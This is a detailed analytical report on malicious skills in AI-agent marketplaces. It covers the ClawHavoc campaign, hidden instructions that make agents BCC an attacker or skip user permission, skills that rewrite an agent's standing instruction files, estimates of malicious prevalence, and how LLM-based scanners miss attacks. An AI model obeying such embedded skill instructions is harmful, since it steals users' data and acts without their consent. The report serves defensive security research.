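Attacks through a skill's code are familiar from other software. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator skill whose script opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. The script does exactly what code in an older malicious Python package did, except that it connects to a different address. Attackers also hide such code in working software. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by Google's file-scanning service VirusTotal, examines a skill for checking the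 odds on a prediction market. The skill has more than 460 lines of valid code and one function, with a harmless name, that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The function runs as soon as the script starts, even if the agent only requests the help message.

An instruction attack may need no code. Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to add an attacker's address to the BCC field of outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. The agent could do this with its ordinary email tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's signed-in sessions, so the attacker may not need a password. Another skill, for the messaging service Slack, barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

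Ordinary software has no close parallel to this, because a package manager doesn't carry out what a package's documentation says. A programmer who read "do NOT ask user permission" in a manual would be suspicious, but an agent may comply. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare the expertise needed to that of writing a phishing email rather than an exploit. Phishing is probably the most similar attack, since it also works by persuading a reader. But people can learn to distrust emails that come from outside, while a skill's text is supposed to direct the agent's work.

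Liu, Chen and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in their 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. This is good evidence that a reviewer who reads only the scripts will miss most of the warning signs, but it doesn't show that most attacks work by persuading the agent. SKILL.md can also contain commands to download and run a program, and this was the most common technique. Elements that manipulate the agent or hide instructions made up 33.1% of the total. One publisher was also responsible for more than half of the skills, so the percentages may partly reflect that publisher's methods.

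Some attacks combine a skill's prose instructions with its scripts. In one design that Guo and colleagues describe, the agent follows the instructions to prepare a configuration file, which a script then loads. Neither the instructions nor the script needs to look fully malicious by itself.

### The consent gap

Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a skill does. The user accepts the whole package after seeing a name and a short description. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill called GIF Creator. It was presented as an image converter, but it could also download and run MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, fetch code and open network connections without further approval.

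Asking users for permission more often would help only up to a point, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. A request may also be too narrow to be informative. For example, a request to run a backup script doesn't show where the backup goes.

Concealment explains much of the gap between what users agree to and what skills do. In 115 of their 157 skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues found capabilities that nobody could have inferred from the public description, most often connections to undisclosed network addresses. The other 42 had no such capabilities, so a user who read everything might have noticed the problem. Careless developers also widen the gap. A user who gives a weather skill an API key to fetch forecasts has not agreed to let the key appear in the conversation.

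### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-known attack on a skill marketplace relied on instructions in plain view. In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported finding 341 malicious skills among all 2,857 then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited the skills with an OpenClaw agent called Alex and checked every finding himself. Koi wrote the report in Alex's voice and used it to promote a scanning product, but other companies confirmed the main findings.

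The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something worth stealing. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 bots for trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Another 28 were disguised as software updaters, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub, to catch people who mistyped it.

A typical skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program the skill did not need. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside. The password was printed beside the link and was meant to keep antivirus software from scanning the archive. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. The command displayed a harmless installer address while it fetched a second script from the attackers' server, and that script fetched the malware.

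The Windows program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. Koi identified the Mac program as a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. On an infected machine, Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents and the keys for logging in to other machines, and it searches for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi did not report how many people ran the malware or what they lost.

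VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2, 2026) traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account. The Windows and Mac programs it analysed have the same digital fingerprints as Koi's, so this account probably published most of the campaign. Ordinary antivirus checks were of little use. No antivirus engine flagged the package of one typical skill, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, because it contained almost no code. The engines recognised the malware only when VirusTotal submitted the programs downloaded through the skill.

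Koi sent ClawHub the full list for removal, but the number of malicious skills kept growing with the marketplace. By February 16, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. The new ones included fake security scanners. The security company Trend Micro examined a set of skills that overlapped heavily with Koi's list and found that ClawHub had taken them down, but their code remained in the project's GitHub repository. Copies were also available on SkillsMP and skills.sh.

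### What 703 malicious skills had in common

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, and 247 targeted cryptocurrency users. Once installed, the helper program committed the same kinds of theft that package malware has for years. The presentation was mostly what was new, because a skill can pass off a harmful step as part of the job, such as by describing the reading of someone's credentials as "authentication setup".

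The 86.3% figure reflects a few campaigns more than it reflects attackers in general. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills. Guo and colleagues began with public reports of malicious skills and searched for others by the same accounts, which favours large campaigns that someone has already exposed. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the collection, leaving 193 distinct skills, and judged 148 of them to be malicious. A reviewer should be wary of any skill that requires an unfamiliar program, but the absence of such a requirement is little evidence that a skill is safe.

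The collection also shows how hard it can be to assign an attack to one channel. Guo and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with a skill whose text leads the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Yet they report almost no prompt injection among the 703 skills, so they must have counted most fake prerequisites as code attacks. Either label is reasonable, because the attack uses text to get a program installed.

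Twelve skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals, its identity or its ranking of whose instructions to follow, rather than the computer. Guo and colleagues consider this kind of skill new. One included a script that replaced the sentence stating the agent's purpose with a commitment to the skill author's project, and added orders to spread that project to other agents.

### Skills that change what an agent does later

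Attacks on the agent itself can outlast the skill that delivered them. OpenClaw loads text files every time it runs, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md, which sets rules for its conduct. In its second report, on February 5, VirusTotal described a skill called devinism, which presented itself as "the first AI religion". Its installer added reminders to both files. Deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines in place, and the agent will keep reading them. VirusTotal calls this a "cognitive rootkit", after the rootkits that hide deep in an operating system. Antivirus software has little to detect because no suspicious program has to keep running.

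Another skill, wake-up, urged the agent to recruit other agents and kept a count of those it had "infected". It also installed a file that made the agent contact the author's server every four hours for new instructions. The author could therefore change the agent's behaviour at any time without publishing a new version of the skill.

Both skills are hard to classify. The creator of devinism called it a "benign memetic virus" meant to show how ideas spread, and VirusTotal thought wake-up might be an art project or a social experiment. The skills are risky if their creators were sincere, and suspicious if a reviewer can't tell. An attacker could use the same method to plant a rule that the agent should always run commands without asking.

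Attackers can use Claude Code's hooks in a similar way. Guo and colleagues found a skill whose setup script added a hook that downloads and runs the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never uses the skill again. VirusTotal found a weather skill that used a more traditional method. One of its commands displayed the forecast and then tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login to the machine. Anyone who removes such a skill therefore also has to check the agent's standing instruction files, its hooks and scheduled tasks, and the machine's list of login keys.

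## How many skills are malicious, and why the counts differ

Published figures for the share of dangerous skills range from under 1% to almost half, mostly because researchers count different things. They may count every skill with a weakness, every skill a scanner flagged, or only those a person has examined and judged malicious. A scanner is a program that reads an extension's files and returns findings or a verdict.

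### Skills with weaknesses

Liu and colleagues made the first large count. They collected skills in December 2025 and removed duplicates, very short skills, those not in English, and those whose repositories had disappeared. They ran a scanner on the remaining 31,132 and found at least one "vulnerability" in 8,126 of them (26.1%). They use that term for deliberate malware, careless code, and anything else that could enable harm even if nobody intended it, such as needlessly wide access to files. They acknowledge that the scanner can't reliably tell these apart.

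The researchers tested the scanner on 200 skills they had labelled by hand. Of its detections, 86.7% were correct, and it found 82.5% of what it should have found. About a quarter is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of skills with weaknesses as Liu and colleagues define them, but it is little evidence of how many are malicious.

Their figure for high-severity problems, 5.2%, comes closer. The researchers rated each of 14 patterns as low, medium or high before examining any skills, and gave each skill the rating of its most severe pattern. Unpinned dependencies rate low, and commands run with administrator rights rate medium. Hidden instructions, scrambled code and credential harvesting rate high, because they "strongly suggest malicious intent" or make an attack immediately possible. The scanner applies these ratings automatically, so the roughly 1,600 skills behind the 5.2% are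 only suspected of being malicious, and some may be legitimate security tools.

The security company Snyk produced three figures from one sample, and the largest is almost twenty times the smallest. According to SkillSafe's *ToxicSkills*, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that were on ClawHub and skills.sh on February 5, 2026. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), explains that the scanner combines fixed rules with language models that act as judges. Snyk's staff reviewed hundreds of skills by hand to work out the eight kinds of threat the scanner looks for.

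According to daily.dev, 36.82% of the skills had at least one security flaw, 13.4% had a critical issue, and the researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Context Matters* (2026) that critical issues include malware and prompt injection, while the 36.82% also covers bad practice such as writing API keys into files. If each payload came from a different skill, 1.9% of the sample was malicious.

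These categories are easy to confuse. The headline on daily.dev gives a count of 1,467 "malicious payloads", but 1,467 is 36.82% of 3,984, so it must be the number of skills with any flaw. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats it as a count of malicious payloads on ClawHub.

### Skills that marketplaces flag

The largest percentages come from the marketplaces' own scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, GitHub and Skills Directory (another index of outside repositories), along with the scan results that the three marketplaces displayed. Around March 2026, ClawHub had flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23.0% and Skills Directory 6.0%. Holzbauer and colleagues call these skills "malicious" in some passages and "suspicious" in others. "Suspicious" is more accurate for scan results that nobody has checked.

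The sites used different scanners. ClawHub combined VirusTotal with its own language-model check, skills.sh displayed results from several outside companies, and Skills Directory applied more than 50 fixed rules. The sites also host different kinds of skills. On ClawHub, 44.1% of skills include a script, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% in the other collections. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a weakness were about twice as high in skills with scripts.

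Two scanners can also give different results for the same skills. Yang and colleagues compared two scanners' reports on roughly 84,000 skills from the ClawHub marketplace. NVIDIA's Skillspector reported at least one problem of high severity or worse in 50.4% of them, while Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did so in 28.0%. Including low- and medium-severity problems raises the shares to 91.4% and 55.2%. The share of skills described as dangerous could therefore range from 28% to 91%, depending on the scanner and the severity threshold.

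Scanner counts tend to be too high because malicious skills are rare. A hypothetical marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 300 (0.3%) are malicious. Its scanner catches 92% of the malicious skills (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It flags 276 malicious skills and 4,985 harmless ones, so 5.3% of the skills appear malicious. If the operator deleted all 300 malicious skills, that figure would fall only to 5.0%.

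Holzbauer and colleagues re-examined high-risk alerts about skills with a GitHub repository, covering 2,887 pairs of a skill and a repository. They checked whether the skill's behaviour fitted the project's documentation and code, and considered the project's age, activity, size and popularity. For instance, a skill that logs in to remote servers may look alarming by itself but ordinary inside a project for managing servers. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

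That percentage is a share of flagged pairs, not of all skills. It is good evidence that most alerts about skills on GitHub are false alarms, but it doesn't give a rate of malicious skills. The marketplaces' percentages imply more than 20,000 flagged listings, so most of them never went through this check. A skill uploaded directly to ClawHub may have no repository to compare it with, which is a serious gap because the ClawHavoc attackers published there. A copied project with a few harmful lines would also match its own documentation, although being new and having no followers might reveal it. Holzbauer and colleagues offer the method as a way to sort alerts, not as a final verdict.

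### Skills that reviewers judged malicious

Wang and colleagues went further and had people check every alert. Around March 2026, they collected 164,778 skills from seven marketplaces, or 150,108 after removing duplicates. Their scanner traces data between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts, so it can detect, for example, when a script uploads a password file named in the settings. It flagged 620 skills. Two of the researchers examined each one separately, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 400 to be malicious, or 0.27% of the deduplicated skills. Data theft was the main behaviour in 359 of those.

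Wang and colleagues confirmed far fewer malicious skills than the marketplaces flagged. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, while the researchers confirmed that 230 of the 37,858 they had from ClawHub were malicious, or 0.6%. The skills.sh marketplace flagged 23.0%, while the researchers confirmed 7 of 30,789, or 0.02%.

Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three marketplaces that scan skills. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scanning is insufficient. But a flagged skill may stay available with a warning, so the marketplaces' scanners may have caught some of the 262. Wang and colleagues also seem to have taken part of their ClawHub sample from the site's GitHub archive, where Trend Micro had found code from skills that ClawHub had already removed.

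The antivirus company ESET found a similar share. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET analysed about 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. It classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or roughly one in 300, as malicious.

JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and checking software packages, extended its scanning to skills in early 2026. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, released on May 20, 2026, reports 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, counted after JFrog's researchers filtered out many false positives. *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, JFrog's guide to its skill scanner, requires high-confidence proof for the label "malicious" and uses "suspicious" for behaviour that might be legitimate in a context the scanner can't see.

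JFrog reports the 969 without saying how many skills it scanned. Holzbauer and colleagues counted about 105,000 skills listed on the two sites on March 9. If JFrog scanned all of them, the 969 would be 0.9% of the total.

In this table, the totals for the three marketplaces' own scanners are the numbers of skills the sites listed on March 9.

| Source | Skills examined | Period | What the figure counts | Number | Share |
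| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | December 2025 | Any weakness | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | December 2025 | High-severity pattern | about 1,600 | 5.2% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | February 2026 | Any flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | February 2026 | Critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | February 2026 | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 | 1.9% |
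| ClawHub's scanners | 18,412 | March 2026 | Flagged by the marketplace | about 8,600 | 46.8% |
| skills.sh's scanners | 86,800 | March 2026 | Flagged by the marketplace | about 20,000 | 23.0% |
| Skills Directory's scanner | 36,109 | March 2026 | Flagged by the marketplace | about 2,200 | 6.0% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs | Spring 2026 | Still suspicious beside its repository | 15 | 0.52% of pairs |
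| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | March 2026 | Judged malicious by reviewers | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | First half of 2026 | Classed as malicious | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| JFrog | No total beside the count | Early 2026 | Malicious, false positives removed | 969 | unknown |

### When reviewers disagree

The number of confirmed malicious skills still depends on who checks them. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, but Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of those 157 (61%). Yang and colleagues also upheld 77% of the distinct skills in Guo and colleagues' collection.

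The stricter labels lower the malicious share of the 98,380 skills from 0.16% to 0.10%. If a second team upheld only 61% of Wang and colleagues' 400 cases, the malicious share in that study would fall from 0.27% to 0.16%. Corrections of this size matter to anyone who uses the labels to test a scanner, but they are small compared with the gap between the 0.27% of skills counted as malicious and the 26.1% counted as having a weakness.

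Reviewers disagree partly because the decisive evidence is often outside the skill. Many of the 220 flagged skills that Wang and colleagues rejected fetched and ran an installer from the internet, or used a password to reach an outside service, but legitimate skills do these things too. Whether an installer is malicious depends on the program it downloads, and an attacker can take that program offline before a second reviewer checks it.

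### Reasons the counts may be too low or too high

Marketplaces delete malicious skills, so later counts miss the ones already removed. According to daily.dev, 8 of the 76 malicious payloads Snyk found were still publicly available when the results came out. Counting only those 8 would have given a rate of about 0.2% instead of 1.9%. Liu and colleagues left out 7,353 skills with deleted repositories, 17.3% of their original collection, and warn that malicious skills were probably more common in that group. If the deleted skills were twice as likely as the rest to have a high-severity pattern, the overall share of skills with one would rise from 5.2% to about 6.2%.

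Deletion also makes old counts hard to check. When Wang and colleagues looked for the 157 skills confirmed through test runs, they could retrieve only 57. They reran the original study's published scanner on those 57, and it detected six.

Repeated uploads push counts up. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 were distinct. Leaving out duplicates makes sense when estimating how many attacks exist, but the copies matter when estimating how often people come across a malicious skill, because each is another listing a user might choose. Wang and colleagues' 0.27% leaves out duplicates, while Koi's 341 malicious skills on ClawHub include many near-identical ones from a single campaign.

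Reviewers can also confirm only the skills that a scanner flags for them. Wang and colleagues' scanner caught 92 of 100 known malicious skills, and between 70 and 95 when it used other models. The skills it missed often relied on persuasive documentation or sent users to an outside download. All 100 attacks had already been exposed, so new kinds of attack may be harder to catch.

The scanner's false alarms are another reason to doubt that it caught 92% of malicious skills in the large collection. In the test, it wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless skills from ClawHub. At that rate, it should have wrongly flagged about 1,900 ClawHub skills in the full collection, but the reviewers rejected only 22 of its ClawHub alerts. The harmless skills in the test were popular and may have looked riskier than average. The scanner may also have flagged skills less readily in the large collection, in which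 case it probably missed more malicious ones too. Still, malicious skills would reach 1% of the collection only if the scanner had missed almost three quarters of them.

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell security products, and alarming figures help sell those products. JFrog's press release says that "the era of 'scan and hope' is over" and offers the company's own platform as the answer. This is a reason to read the definitions carefully, but not to dismiss the counts, since ESET's share is close to the one from Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at a university. Commercial interest probably affects which number a company puts in the headline more than it affects the counts themselves. Academic researchers also have something to gain, since Wang and colleagues were demonstrating a new scanner and Holzbauer and colleagues were arguing that scanners' counts are too high.

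### A plausible range

In the first half of 2026, plausibly between 0.1% and 1% of the skills in broad collections were malicious, and the best single estimate is about 0.3%. The lower end comes from Yang and colleagues, who confirmed 95 of 98,380 skills as malicious. The upper end allows for JFrog's count and for many malicious skills that scanners missed.

The range doesn't apply to a marketplace under attack. The 341 malicious skills Koi found made up 12% of ClawHub in early February. The range may also be out of date. The marketplaces have grown a great deal since these studies, and in July Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

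Even if only a small share of skills is malicious, the risk can add up for someone who installs many. If a proportion p of skills is malicious, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill in 20 random picks is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. That is about 2% if p is 0.1%, 6% if it is 0.3%, and 18% if it is 1%.

### Counting installations instead of skills

People don't choose skills at random, so the share of installations that involve a malicious skill may be much lower or higher than the share of listings that are malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 skills and a million installations, and three of the skills (0.3%) are malicious. If each malicious skill has been installed ten times, together they make up 0.003% of installations. If one of the three is a convincing copy of a popular skill and has 50,000 installations, they make up about 5%.

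Some malicious skills are downloaded many times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) covers research by the security company Zenity Labs on a single family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. One such family could matter more than hundreds of listings that nobody opens.

JFrog found the same mismatch among npm packages in 2025. One campaign used 25 packages and led to more than 2.5 million compromised downloads, while another published about 80,000 packages that posed no direct threat to users. JFrog calls the number of packages "the least useful measure of supply chain risk".

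Download totals can also overstate how many users an attack reached. The attackers in Zenity's research copied existing skills and added the malicious code later, so anyone who downloaded a copy before the change and never updated it had a harmless version. To estimate how many users received the malicious code, a marketplace would need to count installations and updates of each version separately.

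## Scanning: what a clean verdict means

Marketplaces list far more skills than people could read, so automatic scanners do most of the vetting. The scanners described here examine a skill's files without running them. They use five methods, and most products combine several.

### Five ways to examine a skill's files

The simplest method is hash lookup. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. The scanner looks for the hash in a database of previously analysed files. A match with known malware is close to proof that the file is malicious, but the lack of a match means only that nobody has analysed exactly this file before.

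The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub introduced hash lookup in February 2026, when it began checking skills with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packs each skill into a ZIP file with uniform timestamps and compression, so that the same files always give the same hash. The ZIP file also includes the publisher's details, so a copy of a known malicious skill uploaded from a new account should get a new hash and pass the lookup.

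Fixed rules look for patterns a developer has described in advance, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. *SkillSpector*, NVIDIA's documentation for its scanner, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, and another NVIDIA guide lists 68 in 17. These patterns include instructions to ignore safety constraints and package names that resemble popular ones. Rules are fast and give the same result every time. ClawHub's rule engine takes about a twentieth of a second per skill.

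Rules are limited because the developer has to anticipate how an attacker will write the harmful part. Yang and colleagues reproduce a skill for finding lost bitcoins. Its fake prerequisite, like those of ClawHavoc, uses plain sentences that contain no command for a rule to match.

Data-flow analysis marks sensitive inputs, such as a password file, follows them from one variable to the next, and reports any that reach an outgoing network request. Suppose summarise.py, the script in the CSV skill, read the sales table and then sent it to an outside address. Rules might report two ordinary operations, while data-flow analysis would connect them. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation describes this analysis for Python files and chains of shell commands. Data-flow analysis can't help with the malicious version of the CSV skill, because the instruction to upload the data is written in a sentence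 rather than in code.

A language model can interpret such a sentence. Cisco's scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt and has a model list the security problems, with a severity and an explanation for each. VirusTotal uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to summarise what a skill actually does, starting with SKILL.md and then the scripts it mentions. A model helps most when the attack is written in prose. In the Open Agent Security Benchmark, one of the collections Yang and colleagues used, malicious behaviour is described in ordinary language. Cisco's rules alone caught 7.5% of its malicious skills, while the rules combined with a model caught 96.8%.

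Using a model also creates a weakness, since the skill may contain text meant to manipulate the model judging it. NVIDIA has added protections against this to SkillSpector's prompt.

In the most elaborate method, an agent does the audit and can open files, search them and choose what to check next. *AI-Infra-Guard*, a security-testing platform from Zhuque Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also scans skills and MCP servers. Its agent first collects information about the skill, then compares SKILL.md with what the code does, and finally reviews its own findings and drops those it considers false alarms. Tencent (2026) used it in April to scan all of ClawHub, which by then had more than 50,000 skills.

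Another auditing tool, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, which a community developer wrote as a procedure for an agent to follow. It includes a list of warning signs and a step to check whether the permissions a skill requests fit its purpose. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code and let the agent read and search files but not run code or use the web.

### How findings become a verdict

A scanner makes separate findings, such as "this script reads an API key", and combines them into a verdict. Each product combines them differently.

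| Scanner | How it combines findings | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Keeps all rule findings; the model can add findings or raise their severity | Unsafe if any finding is high or critical |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | A second model pass drops findings it can't confirm; the rest earn points | 0–20 safe, 21–50 caution, 51–100 do not install |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | The agent drops findings on review; the rest reduce a score of 100 | None; Yang and colleagues counted 60 or less as a block |
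| VirusTotal on ClawHub | A model judges the whole package | Benign, suspicious or malicious |

SkillSpector gives 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. Suppose a skill with a script sends the user's table to a stranger, and both Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector detect this and rate it as high. Cisco's scanner labels the skill unsafe, while SkillSpector gives it 32.5 points, which means "caution".

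A legitimate skill can easily score higher. If its script reads an API key and starts another program, SkillSpector's rules may report two high-severity findings. Together these add up to 65 points and result in a "do not install" verdict unless the second pass removes them. SkillSpector can also add 10 points when a skill has no "permissions" field, even though the published skill format doesn't include one.

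As of February, ClawHub used VirusTotal's verdicts to decide whether to approve a skill, add a warning or block the download. It may have changed this since. In November, Yang and colleagues listed SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's own rule engine as the site's scanners, but not VirusTotal.

### Six scanners on seven collections

Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these tools. They first gathered SkillSpector's published reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. To find out how reliable such warnings were, they then tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. Two collections contain skills that people had actually published, and researchers built the malicious skills in the other five.

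Four of the scanners run on marketplaces: Cisco's, NVIDIA's, Tencent's and ClawHub's own engine. The other two, skill-vetter and a rule-based tool called skillscan-security, are community projects that had done well in earlier tests. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner that uses a language model with three different models. In this table, the first figure in each cell is recall, the share of malicious skills caught, and the second is the false positive rate, the share of harmless skills flagged.

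| Scanner | Rules and code analysis only | With Qwen3.6 | With DeepSeek-V4 | With GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own engine | 7.4% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 36.1% / 12.0% | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 52.0% / 17.3% | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |
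| skill-vetter | – | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |

Yang and colleagues rank the scanners by F1, a score that is high only if recall and precision are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best scanner was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had an F1 score of 0.943. It missed 62 malicious skills (7.0%) and flagged 37 benign ones (6.3%). No marketplace uses it, and the best scanner that one does use is Cisco's, on SkillMD. With Qwen3.6, Cisco's scanner missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged 17.8% of benign ones, almost three times as many as skill-vetter.

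ClawHub's own engine never flagged a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. About 61 of those 66 came from one collection that Guo and colleagues assembled from real ClawHub attacks. The engine's rules evidently catch little beyond the campaigns that have already hit ClawHub.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner, and the most expensive model is not always the best. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills than with Qwen3.6 but flagged almost five times as many benign ones. Scanning each skill cost about 51 cents with GPT-5.4 and about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6. At those prices, scanning all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would cost about $43,000 with GPT-5.4 and about $100 with Qwen3.6.

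The totals also hide unstable verdicts. Yang and colleagues ran the model-based scanners three times with Qwen3.6 on the same files. Overall scores barely changed, but verdicts on individual skills did. In one of the two collections of real skills, the verdict changed at least once for 64.3% of skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector, 33.3% with skill-vetter and 16.3% with Cisco's scanner. Verdicts were steadier on most of the artificial collections. A single clean verdict on a borderline skill may therefore be partly due to chance.

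In their test, Yang and colleagues left out the real skills they considered risky or suspicious, because the scanners have no separate verdict for them. That makes the test easier than a marketplace, where such skills are common. However, they also did not turn on an optional step in Cisco's scanner that filters out false alarms and might have lowered its false positive rate.

The 45.8% figure suggests that the test overstates SkillSpector's accuracy overall. SkillSpector flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of the test's benign skills, depending on the settings. If at most about 1% of ClawHub's skills are malicious, SkillSpector advises against installing roughly 45% of the rest. Many of those probably have real weaknesses, which SkillSpector is meant to report. But a user who takes "do not install" to mean "malicious" will be wrong far more often than the test results suggest.

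### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues reviewed the false alarms by hand and classified 2,790 of the findings behind them. The largest group, 36%, involved access to passwords, keys, settings or local files. In nearly half of these, the skill was only using an online service in the normal way, like the phone-call skill that sent its key back to the company that had issued it. The scanners reported a sensitive operation without establishing whose data it was, whether the user had authorised the access, or where the data went.

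Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, such as a script that runs shell commands. In more than half of these, the commands used only the user's own input or fixed values. Nearly all the rest were misreadings, such as when a scanner mistook an example in the documentation for a command the skill would run. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control, which is a sign of a vulnerable skill rather than a malicious one.

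Mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour made up 12%. Some were real, such as exaggerated claims or unnecessarily wide permissions, but careless authors produce these as well as malicious ones. Others were scanner errors. Cisco's scanner flagged one skill for using the command line without declaring it, but the skill had declared it in a form the rule didn't recognise.

A further 10% came from text that resembles an attack on the agent. One skill included an instruction not to ask the user for permission to start phase 3 of a task. This only kept a long job moving, but malicious skills use very similar instructions to keep users uninformed. In many other cases, a rule had matched a common word such as "system" or "policy".

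Software installation accounted for 9%. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a well-known tool for programmers, because someone could in theory compromise its download site, which is true of almost any download. Scanners also flagged skills they couldn't fully read (6%), treating an incomplete inspection as a sign of malice. Another 3% reflected the model's own safety rules. For example, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill for having no risk warnings.

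Most of these errors occur because the scanner correctly identifies what a skill does but fails to determine whether the skill's purpose justifies it. Adding rules makes this worse, because each new rule also matches some benign skills. One skillscan-security rule, for undeclared network access, matches 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. If the scanner blocked every skill that matched this rule, it would catch more attacks but also reject many more benign skills.

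### Why scanners miss malicious skills

When scanners that use only rules let an attack through, it is usually because they didn't detect it. Of their 1,935 misses, 1,120 happened because no rule covered the malicious behaviour and 482 because the attack was written in prose. In another 310, the scanner reported the behaviour but rated it too low in severity to block the skill.

Scanners with language models fail differently, usually by detecting the attack and then letting the skill through. This accounted for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner.

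In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses, the agent identified the malicious part but dismissed it. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the skill contained no executable code. This is a serious error, because an instruction attack needs no code. In other cases, the agent advised the user to remove the dangerous part and then install the skill, so the verdict was still a pass. It also treated instructions to favour one company's products as a quality issue rather than a security issue.

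AI-Infra-Guard dismissed the attack in 324 of its 412 misses. It classified 120 of them as outside its scope, including a financial skill with instructions to bias company valuations. In 29 cases, a finding from an earlier stage was missing from the final report without explanation.

When a skill is too long for the prompt, Cisco's scanner leaves out the excess. In 39 of the 66 cases where both its rules and its model missed the attack, the model had never received the skill's main instructions. An attacker could exploit this by making the file longer. SkillSpector divides the work between rules and models, and instructs the models not to report patterns that the rules cover. If a rule fails to match an attack, no other part of the scanner checks for it.

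Better prompts can correct some of these mistakes, because many come from the instructions rather than the model's ability. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter not to dismiss an attack because it lacks code, and not to treat ordinary operations as attacks. They tested the change three times on 150 new malicious and 150 new benign skills from the MalSkillBench collection. With GPT-5.4, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6. In every other setting, false alarms fell or stayed the same, though misses rose in a few.

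### Why the rankings change from test to test

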